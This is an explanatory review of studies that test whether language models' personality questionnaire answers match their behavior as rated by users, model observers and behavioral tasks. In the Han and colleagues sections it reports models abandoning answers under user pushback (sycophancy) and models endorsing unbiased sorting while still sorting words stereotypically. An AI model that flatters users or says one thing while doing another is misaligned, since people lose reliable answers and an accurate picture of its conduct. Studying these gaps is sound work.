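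The convergence requirement is only partly met when users are the second method. All five correlations between self-reports and user ratings differ from zero, since with 500 chatbots even a correlation of 0.20 has a margin of error of only about 0.09. But only the correlation for agreeableness is large, at 0.59. No trait passes the strict comparison. Agreeableness comes close, because 0.59 exceeds every correlation between agreeableness and another trait in the users' ratings, but it is lower than the correlation between self-reported agreeableness and self-reported openness (0.67). The other four traits fall well short.

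Campbell and Fiske also required the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. For all ten pairs of traits, the correlation has the same sign in the self-reports as in the users' ratings, but the sizes do not match well. Extraversion and openness, for example, are strongly correlated in the self-reports but almost uncorrelated in the users' ratings. When neuroticism is reversed so that all the correlations are positive, the ten correlations from the users' ratings correlate at 0.56 with those from the BFI-2-XS, but at only about 0.1 with those from each of the longer questionnaires.

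The remaining requirement is that, across methods, a trait should correlate better with itself than with other traits. Zou and colleagues do not report the correlations needed to check this, such as users' ratings of agreeableness against self-reported openness, although their data are public. There is reason to expect that the requirement is not met. If those two scores were linked only through self-reported agreeableness, they would correlate at 0.59 × 0.67, or 0.40, well above the 0.24 between self-reported and user-rated openness.

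The correlations between different traits average 0.54 in absolute value for both the BFI-2-XS and BFI-2 self-reports and 0.51 for the IPIP-NEO, compared with 0.39 for users' ratings. Zou and colleagues infer that users separate the traits better. Noise could explain part of the difference, since it also lowers correlations between traits. The self-report correlations are still striking because each prompt set only one trait. If GPT-4o had kept its answers about the other four constant, the traits would have been uncorrelated across the 500 chatbots. Instead, a prompt about one trait changed the model's answers about the rest, apparently toward a generally good or bad character.

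The same spillover can occur in human ratings. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) showed people a word-guessing game played by either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot. Readers of the agreeable version also rated the chatbot as more conscientious and more emotionally stable. They may have been generous to a chatbot they liked, but the disagreeable one also made snarky comments and showed little interest in the game, which is reasonable evidence of low conscientiousness. When one prompt changes several behaviors, a correlation between traits is not necessarily rater error.

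### Traits that a task leaves out of sight

Agreement between self-reports and users' ratings also depended on what the chatbot was doing. Each column covers 100 chatbots, so the correlations are uncertain by up to about 0.2 either way.

| Trait | Public service | Travel planning | Job interview | Guided learning | Social support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
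| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Agreement on agreeableness is nearly constant across tasks, but for conscientiousness it ranges from 0.47 in public service to −0.03 in social support, a difference too large to be chance. The −0.03 is effectively zero. Users seeking support could not tell highly conscientious chatbots from unconscientious ones, giving them average ratings of 3.93 and 3.97. The averages were also close in guided learning (4.20 and 4.17), but not in trip planning (4.60 and 3.20). Zou and colleagues suggest that conscientiousness works against the chatbot in social support because attention to detail and rules may put people off when they want comfort, but this would explain a reversal, and the ratings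 don't show one.

Some tasks give users very little evidence of a trait. According to the item list UC San Diego publishes, users rated conscientiousness on three items: whether the chatbot tends to be disorganized, has difficulty getting started on tasks, and is reliable. A muddled itinerary is good evidence of disorganization, but a few sympathetic messages contain nothing to organize, and a chatbot that answers within seconds won't appear to have difficulty getting started. One openness item is a fascination with art, music or literature, which is unlikely to come up in a job interview.

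Users could have chosen the middle of the scale for such items. Their averages near 4 suggest that they assumed the chatbot was competent. It's also possible that GPT-4o behaved conscientiously when explaining a topic, regardless of its prompt. In that case, the users were right and the self-reports were wrong. We can't separate these explanations with only one conversation and one rating per chatbot.

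### Trait ratings and the user's experience

Zou and colleagues also compared the trait scores with users' ratings of the interaction. In travel planning, these ratings correlated with how users scored the chatbot's conscientiousness (0.76), agreeableness (0.71) and neuroticism (−0.55). The correlations were weaker in the other tasks, and in guided learning none exceeded 0.24. The chatbots' self-reports predicted the ratings poorly in every task, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.19. Zou and colleagues interpret this as a further failure of self-report.

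The comparison favors the users' trait ratings because the same person rated both the chatbot and the experience, minutes apart. Someone pleased with an itinerary may give high marks for everything, and the travel-planning figures suggest that this happened. Chatbots' self-reported agreeableness correlated at 0.60 with users' ratings of agreeableness, which correlated at 0.71 with their ratings of the experience. If the character in the prompt had shaped the experience by making the chatbot seem more or less agreeable, we would expect self-reports to correlate with the experience ratings at about 0.60 × 0.71, or 0.43, but the actual correlation was 0.08. Most of the 0.71 correlation therefore seems to come from differences between users' impressions that are unrelated to the assigned trait.

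### Noise, range and the shared prompt

A single user's rating is a noisy measure. Ratings of ten chatbots with the same task and extraversion setting had a standard deviation of about 0.8 on average, larger than the 0.73-point gap between the high and low settings. The self-reports of these chatbots varied by only about 0.13. The short form adds to the noise, and the scale's own web page, Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, recommends the full questionnaire for most studies because it is more reliable and valid.

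No two users rated the same chatbot, so the study cannot show how far they would have agreed. For a rough guide, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found agreement of 0.18 to 0.43 among people who rated the same output from default models. Let us assume, purely for illustration, that one user's rating has a reliability of 0.30, and use the 0.85 agreement between questionnaires as the reliability of the self-reports. The standard correction for attenuation divides each correlation by √(0.30 × 0.85), which is about 0.505:

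| Trait | Observed | Corrected, assuming a user reliability of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 1.15 |

A correlation can't exceed 1, so users' ratings of agreeableness must have been more reliable than assumed. The correction would roughly double the other four correlations, which makes "weak" agreement look moderate. They would still be below the 0.71 to 0.82 that Connelly and Ones estimate for people after treating disagreement among observers as error.

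The extreme prompts, by contrast, raise the correlation by including cases such as extremely unkind chatbots, which hardly any real product has. If the self-reports had half their actual spread and nothing else changed, the correlation would fall from 0.58 to about 0.34 for agreeableness and from 0.20 to 0.10 for extraversion. A designer choosing between two moderately friendly chatbots would therefore learn less from their questionnaires than the full-sample correlations suggest.

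A low correlation also does not show that GPT-4o misjudges its own behavior. Its questionnaire answers followed the adjectives in the prompt almost perfectly. The users' ratings depended on whether those adjectives changed what the chatbot wrote in a conversation about something else, and often they changed little. The correlation could be low because the prompt had too little effect on behavior, and another way of giving a chatbot a personality, such as training it on examples, might produce better agreement.

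The transcripts predicted users' ratings better than the self-reports did. Zou and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 80% of the conversations and their user ratings, then had it rate the chatbots in the remaining 20%. Its ratings correlated with the users' at 0.77 for agreeableness, 0.52 for conscientiousness, 0.40 for neuroticism, 0.32 for openness and 0.28 for extraversion. The self-report correlations come from all 500 chatbots rather than the held-out ones, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little. The gap for conscientiousness (0.52 against 0.25 for self-reports) is the clearest sign that the conversations contained evidence the self-reports missed, though the trained model could also have learned which tasks led users to rate generously. For extraversion and openness, even a model trained on users' ratings predicted new ones only weakly, so much of the disagreement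 on these two traits may come from the users.

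## Assigned personas rated by other models

Zou and colleagues had only one user rate each chatbot. More raters would reduce the noise, but human raters are expensive. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) uses language models as the raters instead. GPT-4o plays each persona, and 15 other copies of GPT-4o talk with it and rate it, at a cost of about $2.90 per persona.

### Fifteen observers for each persona

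The researchers gave each of 100 subjects a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Each subject's prompt described each level with three adjectives, such as "timid", "silent" and "unsociable" for an extraversion level of 2. Unlike Zou and colleagues' prompts, these prompts set all five traits and included intermediate levels.

Each subject had 15 observers, of whom five played family members, five played friends and five played coworkers. The observers had names, ages and genders but no assigned personality. For each subject-observer pair, GPT-4o invented a specific relationship, such as mentor and mentee, and five everyday situations in which the subject's personality could show. The pair then talked through each situation, producing 75 dialogues per subject.

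Each observer then rated the subject on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, with only its own five dialogues in the prompt. The subject rated itself on the same items, with the 15 adjectives in its prompt but none of the dialogues. Huang and Hadfi also recruited two people per subject, for 16 subjects, to read five of the subject's dialogues and fill in the questionnaire.

The table gives the rank correlations across subjects. "Observers" means the average of all 15.

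| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned level and self-report | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Assigned level and observers | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| People and self-report | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| People and observers | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

As in Zou and colleagues' study, the self-reports follow the prompt almost perfectly. The observers' ratings are better evidence of whether GPT-4o acted on the prompt. The observers could recover most of the assigned ordering from the conversations for four traits, but much less of it for openness.

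These correlations are far higher than the 0.20 to 0.58 that Zou and colleagues found between models' self-reports and users' ratings. One reason is that the ratings here are averages across 15 raters. Another is that GPT-4o invented the situations to bring out personality, which Zou and colleagues' tasks often failed to do.

Huang and Hadfi conclude that observers agree with people better than self-reports do. Average agreement across the traits is 0.59 for observers and 0.37 for self-reports, but two thirds of that advantage comes from openness, and self-reports are marginally ahead on conscientiousness and extraversion. The study also has only sixteen subjects. In a sample that small, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.28, so it's weak evidence that people saw openness in reverse. It seems more likely that they saw little sign of the assigned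 openness, because the two people who rated the same subject agreed with each other at only 0.31 on openness, compared with 0.73 on extraversion.

### The disagreeable mentee

One subject, a 29-year-old called Ethan, was assigned the lowest possible level of agreeableness. In one dialogue, his mentor Jacob asks him how to divide a project's resources. Ethan says he isn't great at this kind of thing, suggests leaving everything as it is, and apologizes for not being more help. Ethan rated his own agreeableness at 1.7 out of 5. Jacob rated it at 2.8, and the average across all observers was 3.0.

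Ethan's reluctance to try anything new fits his assigned openness, which was also at the lowest level, but a very disagreeable person would be unlikely to apologize. His prompt also specified low extraversion, and timid people are rarely rude. Ethan has little reason to be rude to Jacob either, since Jacob is also played by GPT-4o and praises each of his answers.

Ethan is fairly typical. Observers rated the subjects' agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the subjects rated it themselves, and their conscientiousness 0.39 points higher. The agreeableness gap is 1.07 standard deviations, while the comparable gaps between people's self-ratings and ratings by those close to them are below 0.27. Two other models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, also showed a gap on agreeableness. The correlation of 0.84 between assigned and observed agreeableness doesn't reflect this shared shift.

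The simplest explanation for the gap is that GPT-4o underplays disagreeable roles. Huang and Hadfi instead describe it as a bias in the self-reports and suspect that it comes from training models to behave as users prefer. But the self-reports followed the prompt, and human readers also saw milder characters than the prompts described. Their ratings of agreeableness differed from the self-reports by 1.19 points on average and from the observers' ratings by only 0.47. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) similarly found that models portray fictional villains less convincingly because of the models' safety training.

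### What more observers can and cannot fix

Huang and Hadfi repeated the analysis with random subsets of 1 to 15 observers. For conscientiousness, agreement with the assigned level rose sharply up to five observers, then leveled off at about 0.85. Agreement reached about the same level for extraversion and agreeableness, and for neuroticism with more than seven observers. For openness, adding observers hardly improved agreement. Huang and Hadfi recommend using five to seven observers.

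Simple algebra produces the same curve without any reference to friendship. Suppose that an observer's rating consists of the assigned trait, an error common to all observers, and an error of the observer's own, with variances a², b² and e². Averaging k observers divides only the last of these by k, so the correlation with the assigned trait is

r = a / √(a² + b² + e²/k)

The table compares two invented cases that start from the same correlation and have the same a² of 0.50. The observers share part of their error in one case (b² = 0.20, e² = 0.30) and none of it in the other (b² = 0, e² = 0.50).

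| Observers | Partly shared error | No shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 1.00 |

When observers share some of their error, most of the gain comes from the first five observers, and the correlation never exceeds 0.85. A plateau therefore means that the observers' separate errors have mostly averaged out, but the average can still be wrong because of the error they share.

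The shared error in this study has two possible sources. If GPT-4o rates polite text too generously, every observer will do so. The subject may also never act on part of its prompt, which no observer could then detect. Ethan's average rating of 3.0 could reflect either problem, and adding a sixteenth copy of GPT-4o as an observer would not show which.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much error language models share when they judge text. They had a model judge the same pairs of answers several times and took the majority vote. Errors on repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

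Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges whose errors correlate at φ on average, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes.

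Huang and Hadfi's observers probably share less error than repeated votes on one text, because each observer had its own five dialogues. But this also means that adding observers helps partly because it adds evidence. Five observers provide 25 dialogues and five points of view, including views from different relationships. Coworkers, for example, rated conscientiousness higher than friends and family did, and family members rated agreeableness higher than coworkers did. A single observer that had read all 75 dialogues might have done as well as the 15 together, but the study didn't test this.

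A human observer, or at least a different model, would be a better check on GPT-4o's leniency than more copies of it. A different model may still not be enough. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) found that two different models scoring generated life stories distorted the trait scores in almost the same way. Their patterns of bias correlated at 0.994.

### Simulated users questioned in three ways

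Huang and Hadfi don't report correlations between different traits, so their study tests convergent validity but not discriminant validity. The scores may reflect more than the assigned level of each trait. Self-reports and observers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated at about 0.90. If the assigned level were their only link, we would expect about 0.81, the product of their correlations with the assigned level (about 0.95 and 0.85). The extra correlation could come from the particular adjectives in the prompt or from the other four traits.

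Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of validity in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. A user simulator is a language model that plays a user, so developers can train or test an assistant without recruiting people. Developers often build the persona from a single anonymous chat, so they have no independent record of the person's traits to check the simulator against. Zhang and colleagues proposed checking instead whether the persona's answers agree across methods.

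They measured six facets, which are narrower traits within the Big Five: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. The last two both belong to openness. Each persona answered in three ways:

- **Self-report:** 18 questionnaire items, three per facet. The persona answered them five times in shuffled order, and the researchers took the median.
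- **Scenario choices:** 30 everyday situations, each with several courses of action to choose from. Every option had a fixed score from 1 to 5, so this method needed no judge.
- **Open-ended answers:** 18 questions asking the persona to recount something it had done. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that rates another model's output, scored each answer three times against a written scale. On one assertiveness question, a persona that follows others throughout gets a 1, and one that holds firm and persuades people gets a 5.

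The second and third methods come closer to behavior than a questionnaire does, but the persona still only says what it would do or has done. A user simulator's job is to talk with an assistant, and nobody observes the persona doing that.

The main dataset has 75 personas (40 fictional characters and 35 public figures) from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on the traits of well-known characters and people. Four answering models (GLM-5.1, Hy3-preview, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) received five descriptions of each persona, ranging from a bare name to a list of traits. Each of the 20 combinations of description and model has its own multitrait-multimethod matrix, computed across the 75 personas.

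### Which facets pass

In each matrix, the researchers tested six facets with three pairs of methods, for a total of 360 tests. Correlations between two methods for the same facet averaged 0.73. They differed significantly from zero in 99% of the tests, but this requirement is easy to meet because with 75 personas a correlation of little more than 0.2 is significant. The same-facet correlation exceeded the correlations with other facets measured by different methods in 79% of the tests, and the correlations between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. It met all three requirements in 68%.

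Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on personas drawn from two public collections of chats with AI assistants, WildChat and LMSYS.

| Source of personas | Personas | Matrices | Average same-facet correlation | Tests that met all three requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality Database | 75 | 20 | 0.73 | 68% |
| WildChat | 100 | 16 | 0.69 | 75% |
| LMSYS | 100 | 16 | 0.61 | 63% |

These results are good by the standards of this literature. When users rated Zou and colleagues' chatbots, none of the five traits passed the stricter comparison. But in that study people provided the second set of ratings, while here one model produces all the answers from the same persona description, which raises agreement whether or not the description is accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and present their measure as a check of internal consistency.

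Pass rates also differed widely between facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three requirements in every test on all three datasets. The other four facets had a combined pass rate of about 52% on the Personality Database, 62% on WildChat and 44% on LMSYS.

Creative imagination was the weakest facet on the Personality Database. Its same-facet correlations exceeded the cross-method correlations with other facets in only 33% of tests, and the same-method correlations with other facets in 18%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to method variance. The choice of facets may also matter, since creative imagination has to be distinguished from intellectual curiosity, another facet of openness, while respectfulness is the only facet of its Big Five trait in the set. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the weakest facets on WildChat and LMSYS.

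LLM judges may also contribute to failures of discriminant validity. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, asked judges to score how well a reply fitted a persona, and measured how well those scores separated correct pairings from wrong ones (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). GPT-5.4 scored 99 when the wrong persona was the opposite of the right one, such as low instead of high agreeableness, but 78 when the mismatch involved a different trait, such as high extraversion instead of high agreeableness.

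Some of those errors may come from overlap between the traits rather than from the judge, because a warm and chatty reply can fit both an agreeable and an extraverted persona. Still, the result suggests that a judge can rate a text correctly on a given trait and have much more trouble telling which trait it shows. Accurate ratings on each trait are enough for high same-trait correlations, but discriminant validity requires telling the traits apart.

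### Consistent answers and accurate ones

The results depend on which of the five ways the prompt uses to describe a persona. The table gives the average length of each description in tokens, the word fragments that models read. The "self-report" column shows how well a persona's scenario choices and open-ended answers matched its own questionnaire answers. The last column shows how well they matched the website's votes, as a range over the four models.

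| Description in the prompt | Length | Match with self-report | Match with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and list of traits | 364 | 0.92 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Name only | 29 | 0.85 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Encyclopedia passages, name removed | 11,683 | 0.81 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Summary of quotations, name removed | 590 | 0.81 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Quotations, name removed | 2,325 | 0.74 | 0.47–0.55 |

Each of these correlations is across the six facets of one persona, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.73 above. It can also be high simply because many personas have similar profiles, for instance if most are more curious than volatile.

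The models showed the traits in their scenario choices and open-ended answers with little loss when the prompt stated them. When the models had to infer the traits, the match with the votes fell much more than the match with the self-report. Given only quotations, a model seems to adopt a character and answer fairly consistently as that character, even if it isn't the one the voters had in mind. The votes are an imperfect standard because they are noisy and cover only the broad Big Five traits. But a developer who saw only the self-report column would have little warning of how much lower the match with the votes can be.

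The length of the description mattered less than what the model could get from it. A name alone worked better than thousands of words of encyclopedia text, presumably because the models already knew the characters. They would not have this knowledge about anonymous users.

Individual personas are also hard to tell apart despite a high correlation. Zhang and colleagues tried to match each persona's scenario choices to the right self-report among the 75. The best match was correct 15% of the time, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Open-ended answers and self-reports also differed in level. On the Personality Database, they correlated at 0.71 across personas, but a stricter statistic that also penalizes differences in average and spread gave 0.59.

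Wigler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 turn the questionnaire scores of 290 real people, along with some biographical facts about each, into persona descriptions of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played each persona in a long interview about its life, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in a personality questionnaire from the interview alone. Sonnet's scores correlated with the real person's scores at 0.75 on average. When Sonnet scored the persona description directly, the correlation was 0.88, so turning the description into a life story lost only a modest part of the trait information.

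The researchers also had recordings of 248 of these people in three-minute conversations. They compared ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, across the stories and the conversations. Nine of the ten correlated significantly, but only at 0.13 to 0.27. Such short conversations are a noisy sample of behavior, which lowers these correlations. Even so, the stories reproduced people's questionnaire scores far better than they predicted how those people talked.

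## Questionnaire scores compared with behavioral tasks

A persona's life story is still a self-description. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instead compared questionnaire scores with laboratory tasks in which a model makes choices. A formula scores the choices, so no rater is involved. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep to a plan. In the main part of the study, the models had no assigned persona.

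The first study concluded that self-reports rarely predict behavior. In June 2026, largely the same team published a follow-up that tested 11 models with a different kind of question. It found that self-reports can predict behavior about as well as people's intentions predict their actions, if the questions name the behavior and appear in the same conversation as the task.

### Four tasks, five scores

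| Task | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game. | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Assigns each word in a list, such as "peace" or "violence", to one of two social groups. | Strength of the stereotyped association; 0 means none |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees each answer again and gives a second rating. | Overconfidence, and inconsistency between the two ratings |
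| Sycophancy | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after the user argues for the opposite. | Share of answers that flip |

Han and colleagues took the expected direction of each association from research on people. For example, more agreeable people would be expected to take fewer risks and give in more easily to other people's opinions, and people high in openness to stereotype less. For a few pairs, such as neuroticism and risk-taking, the human evidence was too mixed to predict a direction.

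The tasks are text versions of tests designed for people, and some do not translate well. The original implicit bias test times how quickly people sort words, which can reveal associations they would rather hide. In the text version, the model must assign every word to, say, "Black" or "White" and write nothing else. A high score therefore means that the model sorts words stereotypically when forced to choose, which is not quite what the human test measures.

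### Broad traits and human expectations

To get variation within each model, the researchers changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The system prompt was blank, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions". They tested whether a model's trait scores and task scores rose and fell together across these runs. The 12 models, six traits and five task scores gave up to 360 associations to test.

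About 24% of the associations, or roughly 85, were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the sample is small, the 52% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. This rules out a close match with human psychology but not a weak one.

If answers and choices were unrelated, we would expect 5% or 10% of the associations to be significant, depending on the threshold, rather than 24%. Something seems to connect the two in many models, even if the connection doesn't follow the human pattern. The system prompt may simply affect both. Runs of one model are also not fully independent, which makes significant results more common.

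Agreeableness had the highest share of significant associations in the expected direction, at 75%, and neuroticism had the lowest, at 30%. Agreeableness also accounts for most of the human-like associations in the larger models. When Han and colleagues pooled these models, higher self-reported agreeableness went with more sycophancy, less overconfidence and more consistent confidence ratings, all as expected. In the smaller models, higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy. The larger models' other traits showed no such pattern, and Han and colleagues describe the agreement even in the most advanced models as sporadic.

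### Personas that change the answers

The researchers then assigned personas to see whether self-reports and behavior would change together. The agreeable persona was described with adjectives such as "supportive" and "compassionate", and the self-regulated persona with adjectives such as "disciplined" and "focused". They wrote each persona in three styles taken from earlier studies, including one by Serapio-García and colleagues.

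The regression measured the effect in reverse, by predicting from a model's scores whether it had the persona. A score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β, where β is the regression coefficient. For self-reported agreeableness, β was between 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the style, which multiplies the odds by about 37 to 81. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiplies them by 0.95 to 1.4. For the self-regulated persona, β was similarly high for self-reported self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9) but near zero for risk-taking (−0.14 to 0.20), and none of the risk-taking effects were significant.

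The self-regulated persona was easier to detect from conscientiousness scores (coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8) than from the self-regulation scores it was supposed to change. The exact coefficients mean little because the two traits overlap and are predictors in the same regression, but the questionnaires clearly did not isolate the assigned trait.

In a summary for a later presentation at ICML, a machine learning conference, Han and colleagues write that what models say about their personality is "not a reliable guide to their behavior". The tasks may be partly responsible for the mismatch. The sycophancy prompt tells the model to choose the most ethical answer, and the card prompt tells it to maximize its points. Such explicit goals leave little room for an agreeable or disciplined character to act differently. Zou and colleagues' chatbots were similarly limited when the conversation gave them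 few chances to show a trait. The tasks may also be unreliable.

### Asking about the behavior itself

Broad traits predict specific acts only weakly in people too. The follow-up therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this psychological theory, the best predictor of an act is a person's intention to perform that specific act. Intention depends on their attitude to the act, the expectations they feel from others, and how much control they think they have over it.

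The team wrote 13 items covering these four things, and the models rated each from 1 to 7. Each item named a policy and a task. For example, one began "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and went on to name the card game. The models rated every item for two policies per task, such as a loss-averse and a gain-seeking strategy. The behavior score measured how closely a model's behavior matched the policy named in the items.

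Each model answered under 27 settings, combining three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds (numbers that fix the randomness in the output). With two policies, this gave 54 pairs of scores per model. The team correlated the scores within each model and averaged the correlations across models. The respondents are therefore different prompts given to one model, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' study.

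The table gives average correlations. For each task, the Big Five column shows the trait that did best, with the sign reversed where human evidence predicts a negative association.

| Task | Policies in the questions | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
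| Honesty (attitude) | Calibrated confidence; stable confidence | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | Independent judgment; deferring when uncertain | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking (intention) | Loss-averse; gain-seeking | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | Unbiased sorting; fast, intuitive sorting | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, answers to the specific questions correlate with behavior at an average of 0.40 across the first three tasks. This average includes intention and one other scale for each task. The most strongly correlated Big Five traits reach only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks.

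The comparison is less fair to the Big Five than it looks. The paper argues that noise can't explain the low correlations, because the items for each trait agreed with one another about as well as they do in people, at least when the models had personas. But that only shows consistency within one conversation. When the same model answered the Big Five again in another conversation with the same settings and no persona, its two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait, so nearly all the variation between settings was noise. By the attenuation formula, a score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.32 for a reliability of 0.10 and 0.10 for a reliability of 0.01. The settings had not changed the models' traits enough for the questionnaire to predict much.

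Personas made one trait, openness, much more repeatable, at 0.61. This gave the Big Five a better chance of predicting behavior, but openness still correlated at only 0.21 with risk-taking, 0.09 with implicit bias and −0.08 with honesty. These three correlations are stronger evidence against broad traits than the rest of the comparison.

### What the questions do to the task

In the separate condition, a model answered the questions in one conversation and did the task in another, with the same settings but no memory of its answers. Its stated intentions on sycophancy stayed similar, correlating at 0.59 with those from the shared conversation, but its behavior changed. The correlation between its flip rates in the two conditions averaged −0.02 and was close to −0.9 in Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

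The models gave up their original answer in 55% of the dilemmas with no questionnaire in the conversation, 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and almost none after questions about independent judgment. The questions worked as an instruction. After a model rates independent judgment as sensible, worthwhile and something it intends to practice, it does practice it, at least for the rest of the conversation.

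Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither dilemmas nor deference, lowered the flip rate to 17%. It also raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. A personality questionnaire given just before a behavioral task can thus change the behavior it is supposed to predict. The team recommends separate conversations for any test meant to predict how a model will behave in use, and warns that a safety audit run in a single conversation could badly underestimate sycophancy.

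Honesty had the strongest result, with an average correlation of 0.53 in separate conversations, but the models differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.86. Seven of the 11 models had correlations of 0.15 or less, so a typical model in this sample showed little or no agreement on honesty. The averaging method gives extra weight to correlations near 1, which raised the average.

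When the researchers pooled the four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive correlations in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14, despite its result on honesty.

### How two policies can create a correlation

Each model has 54 pairs of scores, 27 about one policy and 27 about its counterpart. This design can produce a strong correlation, positive or negative, even if self-report and behavior are unrelated within each policy. In the example below, the flip rates are the real averages from the shared conversation, but the ratings and bias scores are invented.

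| Policy in the questions | Rating of the policy, 1–7 | Behavior | Match with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment | 6 | 0% of answers flip | 1.00 |
| Deferring when uncertain | 4 | 43% of answers flip | 0.43 |
| Unbiased sorting | 6 | Bias at 0.8 of the maximum | 0.20 |
| Fast, intuitive sorting | 4 | Bias at 0.8 of the maximum | 0.80 |

For sycophancy, the higher rating goes with the closer match, so if 27 runs fell near each of the two points, ratings and matches would correlate at nearly 1. But the questions caused the difference in behavior. The correlation also depends on how fully the model follows each policy. If it had flipped every answer after the questions about deferring, both matches would be 1.00 and the correlation would disappear, even though the model would be following its questions more closely.

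For implicit bias, the correlation would be close to −1 even though the behavior is identical in both rows. The model rates unbiased sorting higher but sorts in a stereotyped way regardless of what the questions were about. If stereotyped sorting counts as following the intuitive policy, as the scoring implies, the higher rating always goes with the poorer match.

The real data look much like this example. On sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the scores form two clusters, one for each policy. Risk-taking is the only trait where higher intentions go with closer matches within a policy. To check for such effects, the team also subtracted each model's rating of one policy from its rating of the other in each setting, did the same for the raw behavior, and correlated the two differences. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for risk-taking and fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy. It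 turned negative for honesty, but the team considers that result uninterpretable because calibrated and stable confidence are not opposites and no single measure of behavior covers both.

The risk-taking result is therefore the most convincing evidence that intentions and behavior move together in a shared conversation, although its correlation is the lowest of the three in the table. It doesn't show that the intentions cause the behavior, since the questions about a gain-seeking strategy may raise both the ratings and the number of cards.

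The same check changes the meaning of the implicit bias result. The paper compares this result to compensatory effort in people, where those who try hardest to suppress a bias can end up showing more of it. If this happened in the models, a stronger intention to be unbiased should go with more bias. But differences in raw bias correlated weakly with differences in intention (0.16), and models with stronger intentions on average were no more or less biased than the others. The simpler explanation is that the models endorse unbiased sorting but still stereotype.

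The negative correlation was strongest in the two Claude models, at −0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.95 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and close to zero in Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. The team suspects that safety training changes a model's stated views on bias more than its word associations, which would fit either explanation. A user would want to know about such a gap in any case, but it is a difference in level between stated intention and behavior, and the correlation makes it look as if one tends to rise as the other falls.

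### Why personas did not restore agreement

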